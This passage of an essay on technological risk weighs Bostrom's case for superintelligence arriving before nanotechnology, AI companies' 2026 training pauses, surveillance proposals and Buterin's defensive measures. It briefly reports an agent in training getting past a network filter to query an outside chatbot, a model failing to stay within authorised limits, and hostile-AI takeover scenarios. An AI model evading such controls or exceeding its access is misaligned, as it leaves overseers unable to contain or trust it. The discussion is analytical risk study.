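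An AI's goals also matter before AGI if the AI acts without close supervision. No criminal ordered the attack on Hugging Face. Nielsen seems right that a technology can be dangerous without a rogue AI, but a misbehaving AI is another possible attacker.

### The order of arrival

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because he thought superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but not the other way round. He made a similar argument about asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, in a passage that Productivity Readers quotes.

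Let n be the chance that nanotechnology causes an existential catastrophe if it comes first, and let s be the chance that superintelligence does. If superintelligence removes the later danger completely, the total risk is:

- superintelligence first: s
- nanotechnology first: 1 − (1 − n)(1 − s)

With invented values of 10% for n and 20% for s, the total risk is 20% if superintelligence comes first and 28% if nanotechnology does. Bostrom noted that waiting could still be better if it gave people time to make superintelligence safer. In this example, s would have to fall from 20% to about 11% to offset the danger from nanotechnology.

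In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky gave another reason to worry about nanotechnology coming first. Nanotechnology could produce enormously powerful computers, which would make it easier to build AI by brute force, without understanding how it works. These computers would help much less with making the AI safe, so s might rise while people waited.

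Bostrom's premise is that superintelligence could remove the later danger. For that to happen, somebody would have to control the AI and use it to stop dangerous projects in every country, which is close to the world government and surveillance he discussed in 2019. If several rivals each had a superintelligence, none might be able to stop the others. The premise may be true of a single, well-controlled superintelligence, but then the owner's good intentions matter as much as which technology comes first.

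Yudkowsky's premise applies mainly to nanotechnology. A pathogen doesn't make anyone's computers faster, and a severe pandemic would probably interrupt the supply of chips. Hacking is an intermediate case, because hackers can steal computing power or a copy of an advanced model. Companies have come close to AGI with ordinary chips, so nanotechnology may arrive too late to have the effect he feared.

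The preference for superintelligence first also assumes that people can speed up one technology without the other. This is hard with AI hacking and biological advice, since both abilities come from the same general models that might lead to AGI. Hurrying towards AGI brings these abilities forward too, and at best shortens the dangerous period between their arrival and that of a superintelligence that could offer protection.

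Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in that period is 1% a year. Shortening the period from four years to two would then reduce the total risk by about two percentage points. If hurrying raised the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 25%, it would add more risk than it removed. Bostrom's preference is therefore a poor reason to respond to language models' existing hacking ability by rushing AGI.

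### Whether an early danger slows AGI

A frightening technology could slow AGI if governments respond by restricting AI, or if an attack destroys data centres and chip factories. It could also speed AGI up if a government that fears AI weapons spends more on AI, much as the Soviet Union hurried to build an atomic bomb after the United States used one in 1945.

In 2026, two AI companies briefly slowed some of their work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its trial-and-error training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting outside tests of its models' hacking skills and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

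A wider pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced that it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

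These decisions seem to have depended more on models' misbehaviour than on their dangerous skills. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for hacking, but paused training after agents accessed places that were off limits. Commercial interest may explain part of the difference, because a company can sell a dangerous skill to selected customers, while a model that ignores its limits is a bad product as well as a hazard.

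One company's pause also does little to stop its rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though it restricted access at first. By 20 November, Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks' delay at one company is short compared with the years that might separate a dangerous technology from AGI.

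In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

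On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, described in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, 2026), provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks. By November the United States had gone further on biology, imposing new rules on orders of synthetic DNA.

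None of this looks like an effective way to slow AGI, but no AI attack in 2026 killed large numbers of people. Bostrom expects that if a few cities were destroyed, the public would support measures that seem unthinkable today, though he warns against relying on this. The nuclear powers kept thousands of weapons for decades even though they accepted that those weapons might destroy them.

### Surveillance or defence

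Bostrom thinks only very effective policing and global government could protect the world against most kinds of vulnerability. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. A government would have to build the system years in advance, because a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning.

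He acknowledges that it could help a despot stay in power, and doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh that risk. The danger is especially serious if narrow AI already makes dictatorship easier. Nielsen wonders whether surveillance could detect catastrophic plots and still protect liberty, but offers no worked-out design.

A less drastic idea is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything, because a vaccine is most useful if it exists before the disease spreads. Bostrom's examples include improving the detection of disease outbreaks and avoiding research on cheaper uranium enrichment. He warns that if attack remains much easier than defence, this approach only buys time. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, noting that guns came centuries before bulletproof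 vests.

Defence is also hard to fund, because safety benefits people who don't pay for it and companies therefore have too little reason to provide it. Nielsen suggests a tax on AI danger, similar to a carbon tax. He also advises people who want to reduce the risk to ask whether their work strengthens AI companies or builds defences elsewhere in society.

Vitalik Buterin made the most concrete proposals for defence in his 2025 reply to *AI 2027*. He wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting every wolf. For airborne disease, he gives rough estimates of how much three measures would reduce transmission:

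- cleaner air, through ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light: 4 times
- tests that quickly warn infected people to isolate: 3 times
- a modest strengthening of the immune system: 1.5 times

Multiplied together, these reduce transmission by a factor of 18. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 and says a reduction of this size would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But one person with measles infects 12–18 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would lower this to 0.7–1.0, just enough to stop the disease from growing, while a tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.2–1.8, so cases would still grow.

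The reduction also depends heavily on coverage. If cleaner air reached only half of the places where people infect each other, it would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. All three measures together would then cut transmission about sevenfold. That wouldn't stop measles, but it would easily have stopped the original strain of Covid-19, which each infected person passed to about three others.

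Buterin expects software defence to win in the long run because developers will use AI to find flaws before they release a program. He also wants hardware that users can check for tampering. He recommends countering persuasion with more varied sources of information and personal AI systems that warn their owners about manipulation. If only a few people make the crucial decisions, protecting politicians, officials and programmers might be enough at first.

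He says all this works only if the hostile AI doesn't control every local security force, can't hack every defence at once, and doesn't persuade people not to defend themselves. He thinks even imperfect defences could deter a powerful AI that has a lot to lose. Deterrence would not work on the apocalyptic residual, who are willing to lose everything.

In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that armour is preferable where it works, but pointed out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, since it can't give everyone body armour. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that the hostile AI in *AI 2027* would be developing the defences itself. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, was more optimistic. He suggested asking human experts for their own list of promising defences and checking whether the AI had left any out. He also thought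 that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one could still help, because a takeover would need years of construction.

Demski's objection matters less if the dangerous technology comes first, because no superintelligence exists to sabotage the defences. An air filter will work against a cult's pathogen even if nobody has solved alignment. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because it is about how people respond to danger. He observed that even after Covid-19, governments neither shut down risky virus research nor invested massively in defences against the next pandemic. The Glasswing programme, which gave defenders early access to powerful AI, is a partial counterexample. But installing ventilation one building at a time is much slower than sending a software fix to millions of computers overnight. Ventilation would at least reduce ordinary flu too, so a government could have reason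 to fund it without believing any theory about AI.
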